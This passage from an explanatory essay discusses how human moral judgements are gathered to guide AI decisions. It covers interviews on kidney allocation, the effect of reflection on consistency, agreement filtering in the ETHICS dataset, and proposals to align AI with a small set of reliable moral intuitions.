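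People often gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some held smoking or drinking against a patient because it suggested that he would not look after a new kidney, and others because they blamed him for his past behaviour. A model might assign drinking the same weight for both groups. But if the patient had stopped drinking years ago, people in the first group would have little reason to hold it against him, while those in the second might still do so.

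The participants also used rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent:

- They ignored small differences. One participant disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on years of life instead.
- They used thresholds. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
- They let one feature change the importance of another. For two participants, child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.
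- In hard cases, some chose on a single feature, while others gave each patient points.

Suppose a respondent thinks it matters whether a patient has dependants, but not whether the patient has one or two. She favours a patient with either number over a patient with none by 1.0. A model that adds 0.5 for each dependant gets the comparison between two and none right. But it halves her preference for one dependant over none, and shows a preference for two over one that she doesn't have. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because the model cannot represent her rule.

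As they talked, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but decided during a comparison that they were a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. Some wanted more information, and one filled in a missing detail by imagining that a patient's dependant was a child, for whom ten more years with a parent would make a great difference. If people imagine different facts on different days, they may give different answers to the same question without changing their moral views.

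The interviews have limits as evidence. People may describe a tidier process than the one they followed, and the researchers note that many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Each person made only three comparisons, so the researchers could not test whether a model built from the stated rules would predict new choices better. A poor model also can't be the reason people change their answers to an identical pair, because whether they repeat an answer doesn't depend on any model.

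The paper suggests adding short interviews to surveys and combining weights with rules. Knowing people's reasons would help a designer build a more accurate model and notice reasons that people would reject on reflection. But it would not by itself make their answers more repeatable or less sensitive to the wording of the question.

### Whether reflection makes answers steadier

Reflection could make each person's judgements more consistent or bring different people's judgements closer together. The evidence that it makes individuals more consistent is weak. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this directly in a 2015 experiment by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording among philosophers or other academics.

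An hour of discussion might do more than a short delay. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites earlier research in which deliberation affected the strength of people's preferences. But a stronger preference is not necessarily a better one. The interviewers also did not check a week later whether the four people who had changed their minds still held their new views.

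To test whether considered judgements are more reliable than first reactions, researchers could randomly assign people to click on an answer, write down their reasons or discuss the case in a group, then repeat the question a week later without any discussion. They would need to measure each person's consistency over time separately from agreement between people. People in a group may come to agree because they have heard a good argument or because they want to fit in, as some of de Melo and colleagues' participants may have done. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that hospital ethics committees are prone to groupthink. If people agreed only to fit in, their answers would look more reliable without being any more likely to be correct.

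### Keeping only the cases on which people agree

A simpler fix is to discard the questions people disagree about, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they built ETHICS, a dataset for teaching and testing language models. Crowdworkers wrote short scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality, and other workers labelled them again. The researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement and excluded moral dilemmas.

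Filtering questions by agreement removes most disputed ones, but a few get through. Suppose a designer keeps a question only if five people independently give the same answer. A question on which the public splits 95 to 5 would pass about 77% of the time. One that splits 60 to 40 would pass about 9% of the time, and would then appear in the dataset as settled.

The answers that remain should be much more repeatable, like those to the uncontroversial pairs in the kidney studies. They should also be more invariant, since a change of wording is less likely to reverse a large majority. But agreement doesn't make an answer correct. Savulescu and colleagues point out that most people once believed women should be subordinate to men, and in some places almost everyone did. A dataset of agreed judgements from such a society would have contained that belief. Hendrycks and colleagues also told their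 workers to write scenarios reflecting what a typical person from the United States would think, so people elsewhere might not have agreed.

The main drawback of keeping only agreed cases is that it removes the ones for which people wanted guidance. A hospital doesn't need a model to decide that a patient who is better on every feature should get the kidney. When given a dilemma, a model trained only on agreed cases still produces an answer, based on whatever resemblance it finds to the easy cases, and nobody has checked that answer against a human judgement.

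A designer could instead program the system to recognise disputed cases and refer them to people. That might suit a transplant service, which may have a few hours to convene a committee. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to refer the decision, so somebody must choose a rule in advance. Cases people agree on can support a few parts of that rule, such as sparing people over pets, but they leave the rest open.

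### Relying on a small set of intuitions

In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) note that a diverse, democratic society is unlikely to agree on which values AI should follow, and propose aligning it with a limited set of reliable moral intuitions. They connect each intuition to a cooperative view of AI and discuss tools for collecting them.

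Like the collective method, the proposal uses public judgements and discards the unreliable ones. Savulescu and colleagues also accept that intuitions can justify moral views, but they test those intuitions against competing theories. An intuitionist can give a sound intuition authority of its own, without waiting for philosophers to settle which theory is right. People who would never agree on utilitarianism might still agree that an AI system should not deceive them.

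Researchers then need a way to identify the reliable intuitions. They can test for repeatability by asking the same question again and for invariance by changing the wording and order, and an intuition that fails either test is a poor candidate. Correctness is harder to test, because a stable prejudice passes both tests. To exclude a prejudice, an intuitionist needs another reason, such as evidence that it comes from self-interest or false beliefs, or that it conflicts with an intuition people hold more firmly. People who settle such conflicts by asking which intuition has better reasons behind it are doing much of what Rawls recommended.

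A small set of intuitions may also be of little use in resolving dilemmas. Most people would accept that an AI system should protect human life and treat people fairly, but these two intuitions don't determine whether a car should protect five adults or one child. If researchers add more specific intuitions until the set resolves such cases, they will probably have to include the ones people hold least firmly.
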